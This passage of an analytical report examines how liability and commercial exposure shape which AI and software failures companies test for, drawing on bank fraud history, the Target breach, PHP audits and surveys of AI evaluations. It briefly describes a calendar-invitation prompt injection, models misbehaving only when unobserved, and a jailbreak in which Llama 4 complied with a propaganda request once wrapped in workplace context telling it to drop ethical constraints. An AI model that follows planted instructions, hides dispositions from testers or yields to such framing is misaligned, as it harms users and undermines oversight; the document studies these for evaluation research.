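These results come from a model of individuals, and Shavell (2005) expects many, but not all, of his conclusions about the problem to apply to firms. Attitudes to risk also complicate the results. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that under strict liability, some risk-averse injurers who couldn't pay in full will spend more on care than some who could. A founder whose wealth is tied up in one company might therefore be more careful than the company's balance sheet would suggest.

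The amount a company can pay may also shrink quickly. Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with fictional characters, was valued at $1 billion in 2023. The following year, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Other families also sued, and in early 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five lawsuits, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). When the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, it reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million. Its debts exceeded $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

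*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a buyer called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid just over $32 million for the platform, and that Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain of its legal claims. A bankruptcy court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8. Together the bids come to about a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation. Someone with a $500 million claim against Character.AI in October could have recovered no more than someone with a $100 million claim.

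Character.AI also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In such a sale, people with those claims generally have to seek payment from the proceeds instead of from the new owner.

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.AI told the court its legal costs had contributed to its bankruptcy, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy illustrates the limit on what a company can lose, but it is not evidence that Character.AI tested less because of that limit. Commercial exposure had some effect while the company could still pay. After the lawsuits, it added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth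 conversations with its chatbots.

The limit is far higher for the largest AI developers, so it should matter mostly for catastrophes, which these developers have also promised to test for in their safety frameworks. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model has much less to lose, and may be judgment proof for much smaller harms.

### No search, no findings

The formula also needs an estimate of *p*, which companies often base on past problems. OpenAI, for example, considers earlier problems with its content policies when it decides what outside experts should test. A class of failure that nobody has searched for has no record of problems, and a hurried team can easily take that as a sign of safety.

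Probability theory gives a clear rule for this. If a team tests a class for *t* weeks and finds nothing, its estimate should fall from *p* to

*p*·exp(−*a*·*t*) / (1 − *p* + *p*·exp(−*a*·*t*)).

After 10.6 weeks without finding a flaw in offensive output, the company in the example should lower its estimate of the chance that one exists from 50% to about 11%. Its estimate for the latent disposition should stay at 10%, because it spent no time looking for one. A spreadsheet that records "no known problems" for both classes hides the fact that the company tested for only one of them.

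Even a team that follows the rule can get stuck with a bad first estimate. Suppose four in ten models like this one have the disposition, but the company believes one in ten do. If it knew the true figure, it would want to spend 3.3 weeks looking for the disposition just to protect itself. Because it believes the lower figure, it spends no time looking, finds nothing, and plans the next release using the same estimate. The company bears some of the harm from this mistake, which makes it different from a decision to ignore outsiders' losses.

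For many failures, people outside the company correct an estimate of exposure that is too low. Users post offensive replies online, and customers whose data has leaked complain or call a lawyer. A model's tendency to misbehave only when nobody is checking produces few such reports. An outside researcher could still discover it. Until then, the company doesn't test for it because the estimate is low, and so never collects the evidence that would raise the estimate.

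The standard solution is to set aside some effort for options that currently look poor. Statisticians call this exploration, as opposed to exploiting what one already believes. Their usual example is a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. If he always plays the machine that has paid best so far, he may never learn that another pays better.

In the 20-week example, the company could reserve two weeks for the latent disposition and divide the other 18 as before. Its chance of catching a flaw would fall from 88% to 85% for offensive output and from 85% to 82% for data leaks. By its own reckoning, the company would lose about 2% of the protection it gets from testing, while the expected harm prevented for everyone would rise by about 9%. This is a good trade for the public, and the company would give up little to guard against a bad guess.

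Two weeks of testing provides very little information, however. It would reveal an existing disposition less than 10% of the time, and if only one model in ten has it, the team will report a discovery after about one release in a hundred. When the team finds nothing, its estimate of the chance that the model has the disposition should drop only from 10% to 9.1%. A real list may also have many neglected classes. If there are ten, each gets one working day, which is probably too short to build a proper test. It would make more sense to concentrate on one or two classes per release and rotate through the rest. A lottery or outsiders should choose the classes, because managers who choose by commercial exposure will bring back the ranking that left those classes out.

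Some of the reserved time should have no assigned class, since a rotation can include only failures somebody has already named. OpenAI's outside testers did this kind of work when they noticed GPT-4o answering in an imitation of the user's voice. How much time to reserve depends on how far the company trusts its first guesses and how soon users would report a failure it missed. Any amount is hard to defend in a budget meeting, because a manager who reviews the two reserved weeks after each release will nearly always see that the team found nothing. If she moves that time back to testing for data leaks, the team will probably find more flaws the next time.

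## What does the history of security auditing show about who pays and what gets checked?

US banks, which had to refund disputed cash-machine withdrawals, spent less on security and suffered less fraud than European banks that could blame the customer. But a company that has to pay for failures may still not check the system where one starts. The US retailer Target reported $248 million in costs after intruders got in, apparently through a system that its payment-card audit hadn't covered.

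### Who paid for phantom withdrawals

In 1980, a New York court believed a woman who denied making a withdrawal over her bank's expert, who insisted that she had made it. The Federal Reserve then required US banks to refund every disputed electronic transaction unless they could prove fraud by the customer. British banks denied that their systems were ever at fault. They told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. Some of these disputes led to criminal charges. In 1985, a teenage girl pleaded guilty to stealing £40 from her father because her lawyers told her she had no defence. It later emerged that the bank had made a clerical error.

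Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, described these cases in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993). He interviewed former bank employees and criminals, and analysed victims' statements. He was also advising hundreds of customers who were suing British banks, which gave him access to evidence but put him on one side of the dispute.

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compares banks in different countries. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks became careless and epidemics of fraud followed. US banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, and Anderson concluded that they spent the money more effectively. False claims under the refund rule cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year.

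Anderson gives no figures for security spending in that comparison, and liability was not the only difference between countries. Italy, for example, lost almost 0.5% of its cash machine turnover to card forgery. Most Italian machines were offline, so a thief could copy one card several dozen times and have accomplices use the copies at different machines at the same time. The comparison suggests that liability mattered, but it can't show how much.

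Liability also affected what the banks knew. British banks turned complaints away and kept no central record of them, so they couldn't monitor patterns of fraud. In one case, a bank clerk issued an extra card for a Hastings woman's account and used it for 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank harassed her when she complained, and it discovered the thief only because he confessed. English banks argued that a computer fault would produce false withdrawals all over the country, whereas most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work. But a dishonest employee at the local branch would also use a stolen card nearby, so thefts by the banks' own staff made the banks more confident that customers were to blame.

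The banks' estimates of their error rate show how little they knew. In June 1992, the British minister responsible for bank regulation said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day, or one in 1.5 million. As Anderson recounts, the lawsuit forced the figure up to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000, more than forty times the original estimate. His own best guess was one in 10,000. Before the lawsuit, the banks were like a red team that reports no problems in a class of failures it has never tested.

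Sometimes a bank left a known weakness unfixed. Thieves in Winchester watched customers type their PINs, picked up discarded receipts, which showed the full account number, and copied the numbers onto blank cards. A technician in New York had stolen more than $80,000 the same way several years earlier, and the method was public knowledge. The main bank affected in Winchester stopped printing full account numbers only in mid-1992, after Anderson reproduced the fraud on television. The fix was cheap, and the bank made it once the failure became embarrassing, as one would expect if commercial exposure had set its priorities.

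According to Anderson's *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems*, British banks later limited customers' liability for disputed cash machine transactions to £50. He thought the only disputes left might be over further losses that a withdrawal had caused. By then, fraud was growing on cards that relied on signatures.

### When losses were the better guide

The designers of cash machines made a different mistake. They had brought in cryptographers from government, who expected attackers as skilled as a signals intelligence agency, so the designers concentrated on keeping the PIN secret from such attackers. More attention to losses would have helped them correct this mistake.

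In a 1994 version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson reported that only two of the hundreds of documented failures involved skilled technical attacks. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, a group of technicians programmed a communications device to approve every withdrawal at a machine where their accomplices were waiting. The main causes of phantom withdrawals were software errors, theft of cards from the post and theft by bank staff. About 4,000 people opened bank accounts in Cambridge every October, and their cards and PINs arrived in college pigeonholes that anyone could reach. Anderson's own bank had no way to send a card by recorded delivery.

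Anderson observed that security researchers tended to find simple blunders uninteresting and preferred subtle technical weaknesses. That preference explains why designers overlooked stolen post better than commercial exposure does. A bank that had recorded its losses, and had to pay for them, would soon have given stolen post priority over codebreaking. AI developers who prefer studying clever jailbreaks to ordinary users' accidents could also benefit from having to record and pay for the losses their systems cause.

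Past losses are a poor guide to failures that haven't happened yet. In many countries, organised criminals ignored cash machines for years and losses stayed low, but losses rose dramatically once the criminals took an interest. Loss records work best for failures that are frequent and noticeable, and whose cost somebody has an incentive to record.

### Letting the vendor choose the laboratory

Buyers of security products often can't tell a good product from a bad one. Anderson explains the consequences with an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer about $2,000, the average value. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on the market and the price falls to $1,000. In the same way, a company that makes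 an unusually secure product may struggle to charge more for it.

Independent evaluation is supposed to solve this problem by telling buyers what they can't see for themselves. The US government evaluated products under a set of security criteria called the Orange Book. It also relied on those products, so it would suffer if the evaluators were careless. In the early 1990s, a European scheme called ITSEC instead had vendors pay commercial laboratories to evaluate their products. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that followed, kept this arrangement.

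Anderson argued that this encouraged vendors to shop around for the laboratory that would give them the easiest time. A laboratory could attract business by asking fewer questions, charging less or finishing sooner. In principle, the threat of losing its licence would discourage it from cutting corners, but Anderson suspected that a lack of actual penalties contributed to the failures he saw. He considered the Common Criteria approach unsatisfactory in all of the disputed cases he had worked on, about half a dozen.

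That sample is small, and disputes usually arise because something has gone wrong, so it can't show how often vendor-paid evaluations fail. Anderson went further in a later paper with Tyler Moore, writing that some schemes were so badly managed that approved products were less secure than random ones (quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper*, 2007).

A certificate can leave users worse off. Suppose someone forges a man's digital signature and a creditor demands payment. If the signature software is uncertified, he may persuade a court to order the vendor to give his experts its technical documents. If it is certified, the court might be less willing to order this. Anderson suggested that this could explain why vendors of products that shift liability, such as smartcards for digital signatures, were among the keenest on certification. They might value the certificate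 as a legal defence even if the evaluation found nothing useful.

The Orange Book had serious gaps too, although the government carried out its own evaluations. Both it and ITSEC concentrated on individual components and tended to ignore how people installed and operated the whole system. Anderson cites a survey of US Defense Department organisations which found that few systems in use took effective advantage of their "trusted components". These components also made designers complacent. Many chose a security class that seemed suitable and copied out its description instead of working out what their system needed. Changing who pays for an evaluation can make the evaluator more or less diligent, but it doesn't add missing classes of failure to the criteria.

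Auditors' own liability matters as well. In the 1994 version, Anderson describes a network of more than 40 banks that protected PINs with a Caesar cipher, an easily broken code that replaces each character with another a fixed number of places along. The banks used it for five years, and none of their auditors or consultants warned them about it. Greater liability could have led accountancy firms to test more carefully, but after a wave of lawsuits they began reducing their liability by rewriting their contracts to make clients responsible for fraud control.

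Much like a vendor under ITSEC, an AI developer that chooses and pays its outside evaluator can favour one that asks fewer questions. Having somebody else choose the evaluator would prevent this, as would making sure the evaluator has more to lose from a careless report than from an unhappy client.

### The edge of the audit at Target

Card companies require shops that accept their cards to meet a security standard called PCI DSS, which covers systems that handle card data and systems connected to them. A company can therefore make its audit smaller and cheaper by isolating its card systems from the rest of its network. This is sensible because fewer machines can then expose card numbers, but the audit becomes unreliable if the isolation fails.

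Target passed such an audit in September 2013. Its assessor found that "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" complied with the standard, according to the company's annual report. Intruders entered the network on November 12. They stole about 40 million card numbers, as well as the names, addresses and other personal details of up to 70 million customers.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from media reports and expert analyses. The intruders appear to have begun with Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that had remote access to Target's network for billing and project management. At least two months before the theft, they sent the contractor infected emails and stole its login, which they probably then used to enter Target's external billing system.

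The standard required remote users of payment networks to prove their identity in two ways, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. But the billing system was not technically part of the payment network, and a former Target manager said the company rarely asked minor contractors for a second proof of identity. Nobody has explained publicly how the intruders got from the billing system to the cash registers. A former member of Target's security team thought the company probably hadn't fully isolated the billing system from the rest of the network.

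If he was right, an audit confined to the card systems would have missed the route the intruders took to reach them. The billing system looked unimportant because it held no card numbers, but its connections made it dangerous. Ranking systems by commercial exposure can lead to the same error if the ranking is based on what each system contains. In AI testing, a model's access to a shared calendar may look harmless. But an outsider can put hidden instructions in an invitation, and the model may follow them while it also has access to the company's email.

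The audit's scope can't explain the whole breach. Target's security software sent urgent alerts when the intruders installed programs to move the stolen data out, but staff didn't act on them. Some security staff had reportedly raised concerns about the cash registers before the attack. The intruders may also have used a default account that the standard told companies to remove or change. A wider audit might not have prevented these failures.

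The $248 million figure from the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* shows that Target also had a strong financial reason to prevent the breach. The case therefore better illustrates how a company with plenty at stake can mistake a passed audit for a secure network, and is a poor example of a company ignoring harm because others would pay. A new version of the standard appeared in November 2013, before Target learned of the theft. It required companies that isolate their card systems to try to break through the barrier at least once a year.

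### Code that everybody used

In the Target case, one company owned the network and could have paid for a wider audit. Responsibility is less clear when thousands of companies use the same free software, such as OpenSSL, which much of the web uses to encrypt traffic. In April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that researchers at Google and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon had found independently. An attacker could send a server a short message and claim it was much longer. The server would send back the message along with up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The flaw had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years.

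Before Heartbleed, the OpenSSL project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Many of its users were large companies with a lot to lose from a flaw, but each could hope that another would pay to look for one. Suppose a flaw would cost 10,000 companies $1,000 each. Together they should be willing to pay $100,000 for an audit that would probably find it, but no single company would. Anderson describes a similar problem with home computers that attackers take over and use to flood websites with traffic. He cites the economist Hal Varian's point that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers but would hardly spend $1 to stop attackers from using them against Amazon.

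After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook contributed. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. The companies could have afforded this earlier, but Heartbleed made the danger obvious and the fund gave them a way to share the cost.

PHP, a programming language that powers about 70% of websites, had more support than OpenSSL once did. In 2024, Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues at the French security company Quarkslab audited part of its code, with backing from the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, as heise's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports. PHP's core developers and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund had agreed the scope in advance. The auditors found 27 issues, of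 which 17 affected security and three were of high severity. The budget covered only the most critical components, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025), which invited sponsors to pay for a complete audit.

On October 21, 2026, PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first one in August with help from an OpenAI model, during an audit OpenAI had paid for. Google's Wiz team said it found both flaws independently a few weeks later, using models from Google and OpenAI. Calif used only models that anyone could buy and thought that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

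But researchers had already found the PHP flaws, so the flaws were not strictly a blind spot. According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, and PHP left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Calif then developed working exploits with the help of AI. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that a small team of maintainers already knew about the problem. The people who assessed the bugs underestimated the danger. Better attack tools can make a bug exploitable when it wasn't before, so a team that sets a finding aside as harmless needs to look at it again later.

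PHP's developers had also lowered the priority of a separate class of bugs. According to Calif's *MAD Bugs*, they decided in August 2017 to stop treating certain memory errors in a function called *unserialize* as security vulnerabilities, because programmers should never feed the function data from untrusted sources. They would still fix the errors, but without the usual urgency or public security notices. No company's revenue was at stake, though the decision would have reduced the maintainers' workload.

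OpenAI's motive for paying is harder to classify. Its direct exposure to these flaws was small, because it wouldn't have had to compensate the owners of hacked PHP websites. But it sells AI models, and it presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to search for failures that cost it little, if finding them will advertise its product. That reason is stronger for famous software and dramatic flaws, so the company may be less likely to check an obscure program that a few hospitals depend on.

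Paying people to find flaws also creates work for those who must fix them. OpenAI's description of its audit programme, *Patch the Planet*, acknowledges that many maintainers already have too many reports to sort through. The programme's engineers review findings before passing them on and help to write the fixes. In the PHP case, attackers exploited the flaws, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no large wave of attacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

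### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Calif and Wiz could find the same flaws independently because the flaws were in particular parts of the code. PHP's developers could then change those parts and check that the attack no longer worked. A model's bad tendency usually can't be traced to one part of the model in this way. A model might cut corners in three out of a hundred conversations, then stop when a tester rephrases the request. More training may reduce the tendency in the cases the developer tests but leave it in others, or change some unrelated behaviour.

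This gives the incentives Anderson described more influence. An evaluator who finds a software flaw can hand the vendor a working attack, which is hard to dismiss, but an AI evaluator who finds three odd conversations has to argue that they reveal a pattern. The developer can reasonably reply that they might be chance, and if the developer also decides whether to renew the evaluator's contract, the evaluator may be tempted to agree. AI testers have one advantage over people who investigate bank theft, because once they suspect a tendency, they can repeat a conversation thousands of times with small changes and count the results.

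Even in ordinary software, extensive testing may miss the flaw that matters. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each taking an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find far more, but after a year has only about a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives the chance as 10%, which doesn't match his other numbers.) Software engineers can sometimes remove a whole class of bugs at once. Anderson suggests that if half of the security-critical bugs were of one type, a new compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, might eliminate them all. AI developers have no equally dependable way to remove every form of a tendency such as flattery.

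The US refund rule would also be harder to apply to many AI failures. A disputed withdrawal has a date, an amount and an account, so the bank knows what it must refund. A similar rule could work for an AI agent that buys the wrong plane ticket, but it would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that encourages someone to stay in a bad job for another year, because no record would show how much the person lost by following the advice.

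## What do surveys of published evaluations show?

AI developers publish little about several kinds of harm, but only a few of these gaps are clearly linked to commercial exposure. Companies publish much less than academic and nonprofit developers about the energy their models use, although they know how to estimate it. Academic and nonprofit developers publish about as little as companies do about privacy and content moderators, so something other than commercial exposure probably explains much of the gap on both subjects.

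### Reports that accompany new models

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined the reports that developers published with 186 model releases, plus 248 later sources, most of them studies and leaderboards by outsiders. They scored the reports from 0 to 3 on each of seven social impacts. For example, a report scores 0 on bias if it doesn't mention it, 1 if it says only that the developer checks for it, 2 if it gives a benchmark result without explaining the method, and 3 if it gives enough detail for readers to understand the test and put its result in context.

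The table gives the share of release reports that scored at least 1 for each impact. It also gives the number of third-party entries, where an entry is one source's evaluation of one model.

| Social impact | Release reports that address it | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
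| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

Developers covered sensitive content most often, and Reuel and colleagues' interviewees gave two explanations. An evaluation researcher at a university said that companies concentrate on toxic output because they see it as a corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance matter less to their reputation. A startup employee said that sensitive content is better understood and easier to measure.

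About half of the outsiders' entries also concern sensitive content, even though outsiders lose no customers when a chatbot is rude. Ease of measurement or researchers' own interests must therefore explain some of the attention to it. But the search may have exaggerated the pattern, because Reuel and colleagues used five keywords to find papers on sensitive content, including the broad term "harm", and only two to find papers on labour.

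Developers also differed widely. Google's 15 release reports averaged 1.30 across the seven impacts, while the three from xAI, which makes Grok, scored zero on all seven. The two companies sell similar products and could face similar lawsuits and bad publicity, so commercial exposure alone doesn't explain such a large difference.

The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from about 1.7 for models released in 2022 to about 0.2 for those released in 2025. Some of the fall could reflect a change in which developers were releasing models, but Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting declined across successive models from the same developer. Meta, for example, gave strong accounts of bias testing with its early Llama models but only vague mentions with its most recent release. The average score for bias, however, rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in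 the third, although the third quarter had only 11 releases.

Some missing results appeared later. Google and Mistral published environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large six to eighteen months after release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and its fairness results came out a year and a half later. The delay matters because many customers had already chosen a model by then, but a zero at release doesn't show that nobody ever ran the test.

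### How much more do outsiders report?

According to Reuel and colleagues, developers scored an average of 0.77 for detail, compared with 2.64 for third parties. Much of this difference comes from the scoring method. Every release report received a score for all seven impacts, so one that discussed only bias and hate speech received five zeros. An outside study was scored only on the impacts it addressed, so a paper on stereotypes got a score for bias but no zero for ignoring carbon emissions. No outside source had an entry for labour, the impact with the worst coverage, so the third-party average leaves it out.

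A fairer comparison excludes zeros from both sides. Two-thirds of the scores for release reports are zeros, meaning the report didn't address that impact, and the overall average is only 0.56. (The published average of 0.77 apparently includes more detailed reports that developers issued later.) Without the zeros, the average rises to about 1.7, which is still well below 2.64 but halves the gap. The regression, which also finds less detail in developers' reports, appears to use the same entries and so would have the same problem.

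The outside papers also had to be peer-reviewed to enter the dataset, and academic reviewers expect authors to explain their methods. Release reports don't have to pass peer review. Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail each source gave, not the quality of the tests, so a careful description of a poor test could score 3.

The zeros matter because they show how often developers publish nothing, but a single average doesn't separate this from how thoroughly developers describe the tests they do publish.

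### What developers told the interviewers

The ten interviews contain the most direct evidence for the commercial explanation. An interviewee who works on model design at a for-profit company told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another, at a different company, cited compliance and risk reduction as reasons for testing.

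The employee who works on model design also said that bias gets reasonable consideration but isn't a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". This is a good example of commercial exposure changing when harm doesn't. A shift in the political mood changes how much the company risks by being seen to care about the people a biased model harms, but it leaves those people no better off.

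Other interviewees described practical obstacles. One said that most of the categories lacked meaningful evaluations and that designing new ones took an enormous amount of time. Another, at a nonprofit, said there weren't enough researchers to do the work. An employee of a Canadian company thought developers had stopped reporting environmental impact because the subject had become touchy and they didn't want to look bad. That could explain why a company doesn't publish a figure, but the company may still have calculated one.

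Only five of the ten interviewees worked for companies, and Reuel and colleagues found interviewees through their professional contacts and further introductions. The interviewers also showed people charts of the gaps before asking what caused them, which may have encouraged critical answers. The statement about product adoption comes from one person and includes the word "often". It is good evidence that some developers choose tests this way, but it can't show how common the practice is.

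### Three zeros in 194,955 questions

Reuel and colleagues didn't score reports on dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and left out evaluations that developers ran jointly with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) does cover dangerous abilities. It sorts 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the 13 abilities and 9 behavioural tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

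The researchers used a Gemini model to sort the questions, after checking it against human experts on 597 questions. They found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or carrying out AI research, and none on the tendencies to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. There were 5 questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 31 on cyberattacks.

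These zeros are weak evidence about what developers test. Five of the six benchmarks measure general knowledge, reasoning, bias or truthfulness, and appear in many developers' reports. The sixth, a set of very hard expert questions called Humanity's Last Exam, appeared in none of the reports that Prandi and colleagues reviewed. They added it to see whether a newer benchmark would do better. They left out coding benchmarks because they judged them to have little direct bearing on safety. They also left out SecureBio, a biology test, although their table of popular benchmarks shows that both OpenAI and Anthropic used it.

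These six benchmarks test general knowledge, so they are poor evidence of how a developer searches for dangers. By April 2025, OpenAI was already tracking whether its models could speed up AI research, one of the subjects the collection has no questions about. Tests for that ability are specialised and don't appear in general knowledge benchmarks.

The large numbers in *Bench-2-CoP* should be interpreted as carefully as the zeros. More than 100,000 questions are counted as testing whether a model hallucinates, or presents false information as fact. Most come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and are included because a wrong answer could be a hallucination. Similarly, 813 questions are counted as tests of misalignment, but Prandi and colleagues found that most of them ask about ethical theories, and a model can answer such questions correctly and still deceive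 its user.

Their estimate that 88% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation depends on similar choices, because it counts questions about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions, or about 0.3%, directly concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

Prandi and colleagues suggest that the pattern arose because researchers worried about visible failures such as bias and misinformation long before highly autonomous models existed. This historical explanation seems more plausible than a commercial one, since exam questions were never meant to test whether a model would evade its supervisors. The study's results are still a useful warning to regulators and customers, because anyone who sees only a model's scores on general benchmarks has almost no evidence about whether people could lose control of it.

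By September 2026, outsiders were publishing evidence on that risk. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models with 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the EU code's four main risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They chose benchmarks to suit those risks, whereas Prandi and colleagues mostly chose ones that developers commonly reported, so the results don't show that coverage improved in a year. But a developer can no longer plausibly claim that there are no public tests for loss of control.

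Emmerson and colleagues also show why counting the subjects that tests cover isn't enough. They reworded each item in several ways and then placed it in an invented workplace, with instructions, documents and a conversation history. In one case, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to create AI that would spread propaganda against feminist movements, but agreed when the request came with a consulting firm's meeting notes and instructions to work without ethical constraints. A developer that tried only the plain request would have missed this failure, but could still say it had covered propaganda.

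When Emmerson and colleagues counted only a model's worst response to each item, scores fell by 15 to 37 points out of 100. Some fall was inevitable, because a worst result is always at least as bad as an average. Rewording the items also sometimes changed what they tested. A human reviewer who checked 96 pairs thought that 83% of the new versions tested the same harm as the original, but that only half of the reworded manipulation items did. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is still uneven, and they don't claim to test every ability on the EU's list.

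### What companies and universities study

Research papers also show priorities, and they allow a direct comparison between people with products to sell and people without. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. These papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the study divided the credit among those institutions.

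Corporate safety research increasingly focused on making models behave as intended and testing them before release. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers covered areas that Strauss and colleagues consider high-risk once a model is in use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. If commercial incentives were the main reason for the neglect, we would expect a larger gap.

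Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% versus 12%). Strauss and colleagues had AI models sort the papers on testing, and the models classed only 15 to 35% as dealing substantially with products in use, with little difference between companies and universities.

About 1.6% of company papers and 0.8% of university papers were on factual and coding errors, which paying customers notice. About 0.5% of company papers and 1.5% of university papers were on misinformation, which often harms people who never used the product. Commercial exposure would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small. After the adjustment for shared authorship, the companies had 24 papers on errors and 8 on misinformation.

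Strauss and colleagues found papers on these subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. The keywords for medicine were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search would miss a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. The researchers also excluded system cards, where companies report much of their product testing. The 4% figure therefore describes published research, and companies could devote a higher or lower share of their testing to these areas.

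Developers already knew that evaluations neglected real-world use. In 2023, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, a survey led by Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, found that safety evaluations mainly tested what models could do. It recommended also studying how people interact with a model and how it affects society. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for why the gap persisted over the next two years.

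Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In their view, people with this concern see the model itself as the source of danger and prioritize speculative disasters over the harm products do now. They trace this concern from philosophers through company laboratories to university centres.

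Their second cause complicates the commercial explanation. A researcher who studies whether a model might one day resist being shut down is neglecting medical errors, but not to protect sales. Both causes draw attention away from gradual harms to ordinary people, so they can produce the same gap, and Strauss and colleagues offer no test to separate them. They also mention that Google DeepMind may be publishing less research for competitive reasons, so a fall in the number of papers needn't reflect a fall in the amount of work.

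### The risks large companies admit to

Companies also discuss AI risks in documents for investors and the public. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked 539 such documents from 200 large listed companies for 24 AI risks. The sample contains the world's 100 largest companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. Of the top 100, 32% acknowledged no AI risk.

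Of the 13 in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged that AI could discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human goals or values. These figures seem to support the commercial explanation, because discrimination can break the law and lead to lawsuits, while a misaligned model may not break any law.

But the sample doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, because none was listed on a stock exchange. Saeri and colleagues also excluded model cards and other documents about individual models, which is where developers tend to report tests for misalignment. So a company could test every model for misalignment and still count among the 85% that didn't acknowledge the risk.

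A company can also acknowledge a risk and publish no test for it. Most of the large developers in the sample acknowledged discrimination as a risk in their annual reports, but Reuel and colleagues found any mention of bias testing in only a third of the release reports they examined. The two surveys cover different companies and periods, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they do show that acknowledging a risk in an annual report is weak evidence of testing for it.

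Saeri and colleagues had a better way to look for the influence of commercial exposure. They used an earlier study in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector was to each risk, and how responsible different kinds of company were for dealing with it. Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if their sector was vulnerable to it, with each extra point on a five-point scale raising the probability by 7.4 percentage points. Greater responsibility for a risk made no apparent difference.

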